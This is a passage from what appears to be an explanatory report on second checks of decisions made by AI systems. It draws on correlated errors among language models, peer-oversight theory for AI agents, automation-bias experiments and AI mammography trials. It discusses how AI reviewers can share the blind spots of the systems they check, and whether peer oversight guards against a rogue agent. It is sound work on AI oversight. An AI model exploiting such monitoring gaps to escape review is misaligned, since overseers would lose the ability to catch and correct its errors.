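The first term is the result for independent checkers. The second comes from the definition of correlation. For two yes-or-no events that each have probability *m*, ρ is the amount by which the chance that both occur exceeds *m*², divided by *m*(1 − *m*), the variance of each event.

With *m* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, both checkers miss 19.5% of the errors, or about 98 of the 500. The second checker now catches about 52 extra errors rather than 105, though she reads about as much. If ρ is 1, she catches no extra errors.

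Two people who never speak to each other can still make correlated mistakes, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 300 of the 500 errors are obvious, like a misread total, and each checker misses 10% of them. The other 200 are subtle, like the corrosion refusals, and each checker misses 60%. Each checker still misses 150 in all, but both miss 3 of the obvious errors and 72 of the subtle ones, which makes 75 rather than 45. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.29, and nearly all the surviving errors are subtle.

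Recruitment can have a similar effect. Sah and Stiglitz compare an organisation in which each decision maker picks his own successor with one in which the person at the top picks both. The second more often ends up with two competent people, and also more often with two incompetent ones. A claims manager who hires and trains all her handlers may well pass her blind spots about plumbing on to them.

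A second check can also make the first one worse. A handler who knows that a colleague will read the file after her has less reason to read it closely, and the colleague may assume that she already has. Experiments would have to show how much less carefully people check in this situation, but the drop need not be enormous to cancel the benefit of a second check. If each checker's catch rate falls from 70% to 45%, each misses 55% of the errors and both miss 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%. The pair then lets through 151 errors, one more than a single careful checker would. If their misses are also correlated at 0.5, a fall to about 58% is enough to cancel the benefit.

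The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a broader version of this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argues that extra safeguards can reduce safety. One flaw or disloyal insider may defeat all of them, guards may leave the work to each other, and an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks. The insurer would be taking more risks if the new second approval persuaded it to let the AI system handle injury claims as well. Redundancy can still be a good idea, but an organisation should measure what the pair catches instead of multiplying figures from each person working alone.

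### Reading every file or reading a sample

Superiors seldom have time to read everything, so they usually read a sample. Suppose a manager spends 125 hours reading a random 500 of the month's 10,000 files and catches 70% of the errors in them. If the month contains 100 unrelated one-off errors, her sample will contain about five, and she will catch three or four. Her check does not help the customers affected by the other 96 or 97.

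Her sample does far better against a systematic fault. If a fault affects 1% of cases, the chance that a given file contains it and she notices it is 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.7%. The chance that this never happens in 500 files is 0.993^500, or about 3%, so she has about a 97% chance of catching the fault at least once.

This figure assumes that the manager notices 70% of the faulty cases, which may be much too high, since the handlers caught only 10% of the corrosion refusals. If she also caught only 10%, the probability would drop to 39%. She must also recognise that the cases point to a fault. If she treats the first two she notices as slips and suspects a fault only at the third, she will reach that point in about 68% of months, even if she notices 70% of the faulty cases.

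On these numbers, a peer who reads as many files as the manager is just as likely to find a systematic fault. If the twenty handlers divided a second reading of all 10,000 files between them, each would read 500, as the manager does, and would have the same 97% chance of catching the fault. Nineteen of the twenty readings would add almost nothing to the chance of finding a fault of this size. The manager's advantages are that one person's reading takes much less work and that she can get the system changed. The handlers' second reading catches about 70 of the 100 one-off errors, which no sample of 500 could do, and it prevents the harm if it happens before the letters go out.

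An organisation that can add only one check should first ask which kind of error worries it more. The choice of check also depends on how common the fault is. If a fault affects one case in a thousand, the manager's sample would miss it in about 70% of months, and she would do better to pick files by cause of damage than at random.

### When the second checker is an AI system

An AI system can read all 10,000 files for a fraction of the handlers' wages, and software firms already have AI systems review code that other AI systems wrote. But the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Most measurements of this come from large language models (AI systems that produce text) answering multiple-choice questions.

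Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, called Helm, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, which had 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

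Buying the reviewer from a different company helps only modestly. After the researchers allowed for differences such as accuracy, sharing a developer raised the agreement by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other collection. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Anyone choosing a reviewer therefore faces a trade-off, because the most accurate models available are also likely to be the least independent.

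The 60% describes how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ in the formula above describes how often they are wrong on the same questions. The two can be combined for a simple kind of review, in which the reviewing model answers the question itself and objects if its answer differs. It then misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer. Suppose the reviewer is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong. With 60% agreement it misses 30% of the errors, but it would miss only 17% if the models chose their wrong answers at random.

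Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by having one model grade the others against its own answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was particularly strong for models from the grader's own company or family. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. For the insurer, this means a weak AI reviewer of a strong AI system would produce many false alarms.

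Their third experiment is closer to office work. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If two checkers' misses were correlated that strongly, the pair would miss 113 of the insurer's 500 errors, compared with 150 for one checker and 45 for an independent pair. The true correlation may be lower, because judging a résumé is subjective, and when the human rating was off, two models that both rated the match correctly would appear to have made the same error.

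The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. An applicant needs only one firm to say yes, so this is Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy on a large scale. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so error doesn't explain the whole gap, but twenty different models may still provide few second chances.

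Questions that every model gets wrong are more direct evidence that models' errors are correlated. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 such questions among more than 12,000 put to 37 models. If each model had independently got half the questions wrong, the expected number would be practically zero. A few of the 160 may just have a mistake in the answer key.

Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because we only know which model is best after marking the answers. Even so, a vote of 15 reasonably accurate models would have been right much more often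 if their errors had been independent.

More encouragingly, at least one of the 15 models in the same study was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a vote, a lone correct model loses. If the organisation instead sent every disagreement to a person, a wrong answer could get through only when all 15 models gave it, which could happen on at most 1.6% of questions. Like any rule that lets a single checker stop the work, this would produce a great many referrals, and the person would still have to work out which model was right.

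All this evidence comes from tests with short, fixed answers, and reviewing a claim with photographs and an invoice is a different task. A reviewing system that sees other documents, or answers a narrower question ("does the invoice mention a burst?"), might well be more independent than the systems in these tests. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates for each pair of model and grader on cases with known answers. The insurer could do this with a few hundred claims that experienced handlers have already settled.

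### Being able to stop an error

Computer scientists have also studied second checks without using error rates. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) counts the decision makers who had the power to prevent a harm. In the paper, an agent is *responsible* for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have avoided that outcome whatever the others did. An arrangement ensures *peer k-oversight* if every harmful outcome that can occur has at least *k* responsible agents.

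The main example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory borders two lakes and must dump its waste into one of them. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. The factories act in order. If one AI agent decides for all of them, an arrangement called one-oversight, it can always spread the waste evenly, so it alone is responsible whenever fish die.

Now suppose three agents share the decisions. Red controls factories 1 and 4, Amber controls 2 and 5, and Green controls 3 and 6. If each lake has received one load after the first three factories have dumped, no lake can reach four, because only two of the remaining factories border each lake. Otherwise one lake has two loads, and it will reach four only if both of the remaining factories beside it dump there too. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent can save the fish by choosing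 the other lake, so if the fish die, two agents could have prevented it.

Two agents would have been enough. If one controls factories 1 to 3 and the other controls 4 to 6, each can keep all the fish alive by spreading its own three loads evenly. More generally, Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions ensures *k*-oversight, then a division among just *k* agents does too. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists.

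The proof gives every decision point a number that measures how far it is from disaster. The number is at least *k* at the start and 0 once the harm has happened. It falls by at most one at each step, and at every point some available step doesn't lower it. Agent 1 decides at every point numbered 1, agent 2 at every point numbered 2, and so on. On any path to disaster, each agent must therefore have lowered the number at some point when it could have chosen not to.

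The definition is useful for spotting checks that exist only on paper. Take the harm to be a wrong refusal letter. If the handler and her colleague can each stop the letter, the insurer has two-oversight. If the handler needs the manager's approval to overturn a recommendation, it doesn't even have one-oversight. When she accepts a wrong recommendation, the manager never sees the file, and the handler could not have been sure of stopping the letter either, because the manager might have overruled her. By this definition nobody is responsible. (Mohsen and Naumov discuss a different definition under which the handler would be, because accepting the recommendation removed the last chance of avoiding the harm.)

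They present peer oversight as protection against both error-prone AI agents and a single rogue one. This claim is too strong if the agents can't tell when something is going wrong. In the factory example, every agent can know how much waste is already in each lake and how much will kill the fish. A claims handler often doesn't know that the refusal in front of her is wrong, so her power to stop it doesn't help the customer. The independent pair that misses 45 errors and the relaxed pair that misses 151 both have perfect two-oversight of every letter they send. Two copies of the same language model would also have perfect two-oversight, even if they misread every invoice in the same way.

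## How people check AI alone, in pairs and under a superior

A claims handler with the authority to stop an incorrect letter still has to notice the error. Psychologists can measure how often people notice errors by planting some in an automated system's output and counting how many the checker misses. They can also vary whether the checker works alone or with a partner, and whether she expects to explain her decisions to someone. Many of the early experiments used flight simulators, with automation far simpler than today's AI systems.

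### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, a report the American psychologist Linda Skitka wrote for NASA around 2000, describes five studies of automation bias. In one, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges, and they pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge went into the red. Over the eight flights, 100 events required a response.

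Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44, or about four in ten. Psychologists call these misses *omission errors*. The students with the aid also made *commission errors*, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have seen from the gauges or the map that each one was wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

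Yet the aid improved the students' overall performance. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. The aid itself was right on 88, so it would have done almost as well without a student. The students and the aid therefore barely achieved what *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls *synergy*, where a person and an AI system together outperform either alone. The paper treats synergy as more demanding than error detection.

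Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer. The correlations were moderate, and Skitka asked about these beliefs only after the flights. Students who had caught the aid making mistakes would have rated it as less reliable, so good checking may have led to suspicion as well as resulting from it.

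### Adding a second crew member

Skitka then tested whether a partner would help. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in 48 crews of two. Over four flights, the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the two-person crews, the pilot used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the display but was also given 75 multiplication problems to simulate a real co-pilot's other duties.

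The crews of two did no better than the students who flew alone. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large, but could have missed a small one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), where teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

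The second person may have added so little because of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person does less because someone else is also responsible. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, cited by Skitka, groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The two students may also have made correlated errors because they were looking at the same screen and listening to the same faulty aid. The co-pilots may have been too busy multiplying, or may have noticed problems without persuading the pilot to act.

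The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. If people make less effort because they share a task, an organisation should have each person record a separate judgement to see who missed what. If the same advice misleads them both, the organisation should hide it from the second person until she has reached her own view. If the second person is overworked, neither remedy will help much. An insurer could try to address all three causes by giving a colleague the plumber's invoice without the AI system's recommendation, asking her to write down her decision, and reducing her other work.

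The students were equals, so this is evidence about peer checks. But they monitored the same events at the same time, whereas a colleague who reviews a claim usually examines a decision the handler has already made. She has more time than a co-pilot watching a gauge that goes into the red for ten seconds, but seeing the handler's decision could sway her much as the aid swayed the students.

Training people worked better than giving them a partner. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions, told a second that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference, and nothing she tried reduced omission errors.

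This gives some support to the EU AI Act's emphasis on making overseers aware of automation bias. But students who had just learned about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. An awareness course might help the insurer's handlers question the corrosion refusals, but on this evidence it would do little to help them spot a forged invoice that the system failed to flag.

### Answering to someone

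People are also more careful when they are told that they will have to explain what they did. For his 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Adam Wilkins reviewed the research and found only two published experiments on accountability in people's work with automation. They were a separate 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss. Wilkins reports that accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors in both. The 2017 study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, involved just 52 undergraduates, who carried out a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time.

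The results with professional pilots were less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes went wrong. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar link among students and commercial pilots.

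Perhaps professional pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter's announcement adds nothing, while students taking part for course credit have more room to improve. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so the link between the two is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. If the link is causal, changing a reporting line or adding a reviewer will improve checking only if it changes what the handler feels accountable for.

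Most of this research is of little use for understanding how people answer to a colleague. Wilkins notes that in earlier studies the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed in the room. He therefore had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner, without such a figure present. He told half of them that someone would interview them afterwards, and the other half that he was not collecting data.

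The two groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how much they shared, their own score and the automated partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's direct measure of accountability. The published version, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), describes the game as a more "laterally controlled" task. That phrase refers to the person's relationship with the automated partner, not with the interviewer, who was a stranger rather than a colleague. People who believe that nobody is recording their choices may also play differently for reasons unrelated to accountability.

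### When having to explain improves judgement

Accountability can improve judgement or make it worse, according to *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter by Tetlock and Mellers about intelligence analysts. In some experiments, people who had to explain themselves estimated probabilities more accurately and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In others, they became defensive, persisted with failing decisions or let irrelevant details distract them.

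*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a widely used review of the psychological research, concludes that accountability makes people think more carefully when they don't know what their audience believes, when they learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves, and when the audience judges how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. Little of the research involved automation, so applying these conditions to people who check AI is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

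The condition about the audience's beliefs follows from Tetlock's assumption, in *Accountability*, that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. If they know what the audience thinks, the easiest way to get its approval is to agree. If they don't know, they have to prepare for objections from any direction, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism".

Professionals seem to behave similarly. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push them towards information acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, and did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla also warn, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, that guessing at someone else's preferences can lead to worse decisions,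 even though accountability often increases effort.

A manager will usually fail this test. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters to find out what the public wants. A claims handler can tell what her manager wants without that effort, because the manager sends out turnaround figures every month and may have chosen the AI system. Accepting the system's recommendation is then the quickest decision and the one the manager seems least likely to question.

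A handler also knows her reviewer's views if the reviewer sits at the next desk and the two have been complaining about the system for months. If she knows that the reviewer distrusts AI, she could raise too many objections instead of too few. An insurer could make the reviewer's views harder to guess by drawing each reviewer at random from another team, or by having a manager ask to hear about wrong recommendations without revealing which ones she suspects. But people who work together soon learn each other's opinions, so this advantage may fade.

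Timing matters because someone who has committed to a decision has a reason to defend it. If the manager first asks about the burst-pipe refusal after the customer complains, the handler will probably look for reasons why it was right. A handler who knows from the start that a colleague might read the file can still change her mind. A manager can get the same effect by announcing that she will read a random sample, even if she reads it weeks later. The warning has to come before the handler sees the evidence and, with an AI system, ideally before she sees the recommendation, because the recommendation already gives her a position to defend.

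### Judging the process or the result

The third condition has caused more argument because it affects how organisations pay and promote people. *Process accountability* means that the forum judges how the actor reached a decision, for example by asking whether the handler compared the system's reason with the plumber's invoice. *Outcome accountability* means that it judges the result, for example by counting how many of her refusals the insurer later had to reverse.

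Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each. Judging people by results can punish bad luck and reward good luck, and it encourages manipulation. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they adjusted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. A handler whose bonus depended on few reversals could pay every doubtful claim to avoid them.

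Process accountability can turn into a ritual in which people put their effort into convincing superiors that they are rigorous, or colleagues approve each other's work as a mutual favour. Tetlock and Mellers also note that peer reviewers can miss errors in draft reports because they think too much like each other or because a dogmatic superior has intimidated them. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging process, but it also points out blind spots in that research, so the third condition is not a rule for every workplace.

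On balance, this condition favours a colleague over a manager. The colleague understands the work well enough to ask why the handler believed the word "corrosion" and ignored the word "burst". The manager mostly sees turnaround times and totals, so she tends to judge results whether she means to or not. However, the manager can open a few files and ask the same questions, and a colleague who wants to get home can approve after a glance at the log shows that the handler opened the invoice. The kind of accountability depends on what the checker examines, and her rank only partly determines that.

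An organisation can also judge people on both how they make decisions and how those decisions turn out. Tetlock and Mellers describe banking rules that let traders profit from good results only while they keep within set limits on risk. A trader who makes a large profit by breaking those limits can lose her job. Under a comparable rule, the insurer would require handlers to check the stated reason for every refusal against the documents, and would use later reversals to find out whether that check works.

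Whichever it chooses, the organisation should count false alarms as well as misses, because accountability may make handlers more suspicious without making them more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers raise the same possibility for intelligence analysts.

### Newer experiments on reviewing AI output

More recent experiments mostly vary the conditions under which one person reviews AI output. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants evaluated AI-generated suggestions. Some participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and some had to type in the correct value when they flagged an error. The typing requirement led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong suggestions.

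This problem is worse if the insurer's handlers need a manager's approval to overturn a recommendation. Adding a second reviewer may not help much if objecting is laborious for her too. Making it as easy to reject a recommendation as to accept it would probably cost less than hiring her. The insurer could ask for any written reason later, or ask for one whether the handler accepts or rejects the recommendation.

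Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any other factor in the study, including demographics. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, which suggests that they weren't simply rejecting everything. This fits Skitka's finding about students who thought their aid was unreliable, and here the researchers describe the attitudes as existing before the task. Two reviewers who both like the AI system could therefore do worse than one sceptic. A manager who picks enthusiasts to introduce the system should probably ask someone else to check it.

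People may also become less watchful the longer a system works well. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or error rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

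Spatola argues that organisations add to the problem when they combine productivity targets with approval from above, because it then makes sense for employees to rely on the system. The insurer's handlers, with 25 claims a day, seem to be in a similar situation. His argument is a reason to doubt that a superior's involvement always makes people more careful, though it is his interpretation and not based on a direct comparison of employees with and without a manager.

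Explanations from the AI system do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and in a simulated radiology task. They did not reduce the errors caused by over-reliance, and sometimes increased them, although people finished faster and often made more accurate decisions overall. A Stanford analysis cited by Spatola may help to explain such results. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the answer. A one-line reason that mentions corrosion does not meet the first condition, because the handler still has to find and read the invoice to check whether the reason is right.

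### The missing comparison

None of these newer experiments compares one reviewer with two, or a colleague with a manager. Nobody appears to have run the obvious experiment, which is to give people the same AI output with the same planted errors and randomly assign them to answer to nobody, to an equal or to a superior. The equal and the superior would need the same access to the files and would have to ask the same questions. Otherwise, any difference between their groups could come from closeness to the work rather than authority.

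Such an experiment would be hard to make realistic because errors are usually much rarer in real work than in a laboratory. Skitka's students met 12 faulty outputs in about 67 minutes of flying, one every five or six minutes. If 3% of the insurer's recommendations are wrong, a handler who reviews 25 claims a day meets about three every four days. She has much longer to get used to the system being right, so the laboratory figures could easily understate how often handlers like her miss an error. They could also overstate it, since she has more time for each decision and knows far more about insurance claims than a student knows about flying.

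The experiment also needs many claims because errors are rare. Suppose that handlers who answer to a colleague miss 30% of errors and those who answer to a manager miss 20%. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 290 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At a natural error rate of 3%, this means nearly 10,000 claims per group, which is the insurer's output for a month. In practice they would need more, because the same handler's decisions tend to resemble each other. Planting extra errors reduces the number of claims needed but gives the handlers more reason to be suspicious.

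Career pressures are even harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Students who take part for course credit don't depend on the experimenter for promotion, and paired strangers won't have to keep working together. The laboratory results therefore can't settle whether a manager's power over pay makes handlers more careful or more secretive, or whether colleagues who swap roles are too lenient. An insurer could test both questions by planting known errors for several months, varying who reviews the files, and stopping the wrong letters before they reach customers.

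## Second readers and two-person approval

Breast screening provides some of the evidence that laboratory studies lack. In European programmes, two radiologists usually judge every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and most of the cancers they miss become known within about two years. Researchers have also tested using an AI system to replace the second radiologist or to select which women need one.

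### How a second reading works

Second readings differ in whether the second reader sees the first verdict, what counts as a disagreement, who settles it, and what the first reader is later told. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the procedure in Skåne, in southern Sweden. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) describes the procedure New South Wales, Australia, used before it introduced AI.

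| Programme | Second reader sees the first verdict? | What triggers a further look | Who then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skåne | Yes | A reader refers a difficult case | Two radiologists together |
| Germany | No | Either reader finds the images suspicious | Both readers and at least one head radiologist |
| New South Wales | No | The two readers disagree | A third radiologist |

In Germany and New South Wales, the second reader makes an *independent* judgement, because she examines the images without knowing what her colleague concluded. In Skåne she does know, so her work is partly *confirmation*, and she may search less hard if her colleague saw nothing suspicious. An insurer that shows a colleague the handler's decision above the plumber's invoice is also asking for confirmation, even if its managers call the check an independent review.

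The German trigger is sensitive because one worried reader is enough to call a conference. It would produce many false alarms if the conference didn't remove most of them. Of the 461,818 women whom Eisemann and colleagues studied, 54,337 had their images discussed at a conference. The conferences cleared nearly two thirds of them and recalled 19,330 for further tests, which found 2,881 cancers. A conference can also clear a woman who has cancer, overruling a reader who was right to be worried. If both readers miss a cancer, no conference is held.

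Both original readers attend the German conference, so the one who saw nothing finds out at once what her colleague saw. A third radiologist who arbitrates alone can settle a case without either reader hearing about it. When both readers miss a cancer, they find out much later, if at all, when doctors diagnose it as an *interval cancer*, one found after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The insurer has no equivalent record, because a customer who believes her refusal letter never contacts the company again.

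Lång and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer found for roughly every 2,300 second readings, which would take a radiologist about 45 hours at the 50 readings an hour they assume. Few people would object to spending the time this way, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

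### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on AI and second readers comes from a randomised trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI, as was usual in Skåne.

In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots, but the researchers asked radiologists to display these marks only after reading the images themselves. The researchers also told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

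The counts below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), except the interval cancer counts, which come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
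| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among the recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with seven more false alarms. The results on interval cancers are less clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate with AI is 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. ecancer's claim that AI support "reduces" these cancers by 12% is therefore too strong.

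Gommers and colleagues also found that *sensitivity*, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. But sensitivity can also rise when screening finds more harmless growths, which doesn't help patients. These growths count as successes when found but are never counted as misses, because they would never have caused symptoms. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and finding those early may well help, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless.

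### What the trial compared

MASAI compared a whole procedure (AI scores, marks, a recall instruction, and one or two radiologists) with two radiologists who had no AI, so it wasn't a direct comparison of one radiologist with two. It had no group with a single radiologist and no AI, or with AI and two radiologists for every woman. The trial therefore can't show how many cancers the programme lost by dropping second readings, only that the AI more than made up for any loss. Two radiologists with AI might have found more cancers still.

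The second radiologist also continued to read the examinations where she was most useful. In the interim results for about 40,000 women screened with AI, Lång and colleagues report that the 7% of examinations with the top score accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. In the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists reading alone found six cancers. A second reader would have had little to find there unless the first was missing many cancers. This supports dropping second readings only for women whom a well-tested system rates as low risk.

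Another reason for caution is that all the readings took place at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two were allowed to read alone. In the control group, the second readers knew the first reader's verdict. If independent double reading catches more cancers than the kind used in Skåne, it would be harder for AI to match in Germany. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read every examination.

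An AI system can also act as a separate reader whose opinion the radiologists don't see, as in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and the AI system read every woman's images, so the researchers could work out what each combination would have found. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer, which was close enough for it to count as non-inferior. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone.

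These results are encouraging for AI as an independent reader, but the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD knew that a human colleague was reading the same images. A radiologist paired only with an AI might become more or less careful, and we can't tell which from this study's design.

### Routine practice and the decisions of 2026

Eisemann and colleagues studied ordinary practice at 12 German screening sites, where two human readers still read each examination. Each radiologist chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a *safety net* for examinations that the radiologist judged unsuspicious but the AI system rated highly suspicious. In these cases, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

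The radiologist had therefore judged the examination normal before she saw the system's alert, much as she might have before hearing from an independent colleague. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about an eighth of the cancers in the AI group, although the other reader might have caught some of them anyway. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations that the system had tagged as normal to a conference, and found 20 cancers among them.

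After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and radiologists recalled about the same share of women. Before adjustment, they recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the other, so the recall comparison depends heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, which meant the two groups differed from the start, and no adjustment is certain to remove every difference. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the system. The study is useful evidence that AI support can work across many sites and machines, but it doesn't show whether a reader can be removed.

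Health services have started to act on results like these. In January 2026, Rough reported that BreastScreen NSW would replace one of the two initial radiologists with AI for all women having their first screening mammogram. Callbacks had fallen by 20% during a staged rollout. This is good news only if missed cancers haven't risen, since a reader that flagged fewer scans overall would also reduce callbacks. New Zealand's health minister has announced a move towards buying and validating an AI second reader. *A second set of eyes for BreastScreen Aotearoa* (Sowerby, 2026) welcomes the plan but calls for public scrutiny of it.

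England has chosen to run a larger trial first. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced the start of recruitment in November 2026. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years, and the trial will test whether most images need only one specialist if AI assists. unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026), a Hong Kong report, says that in one group the AI will grade images before the specialists see them, and in another it will check them afterwards. If so, the trial may help show how much the order matters.

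None of this means the insurer can drop a human check. In breast screening, the AI system gives an opinion on images that a radiologist also judges. At the insurer, the AI system makes the recommendation and the handler is already the second reader, so removing her would leave nobody to disagree with it.

### When the AI system is wrong

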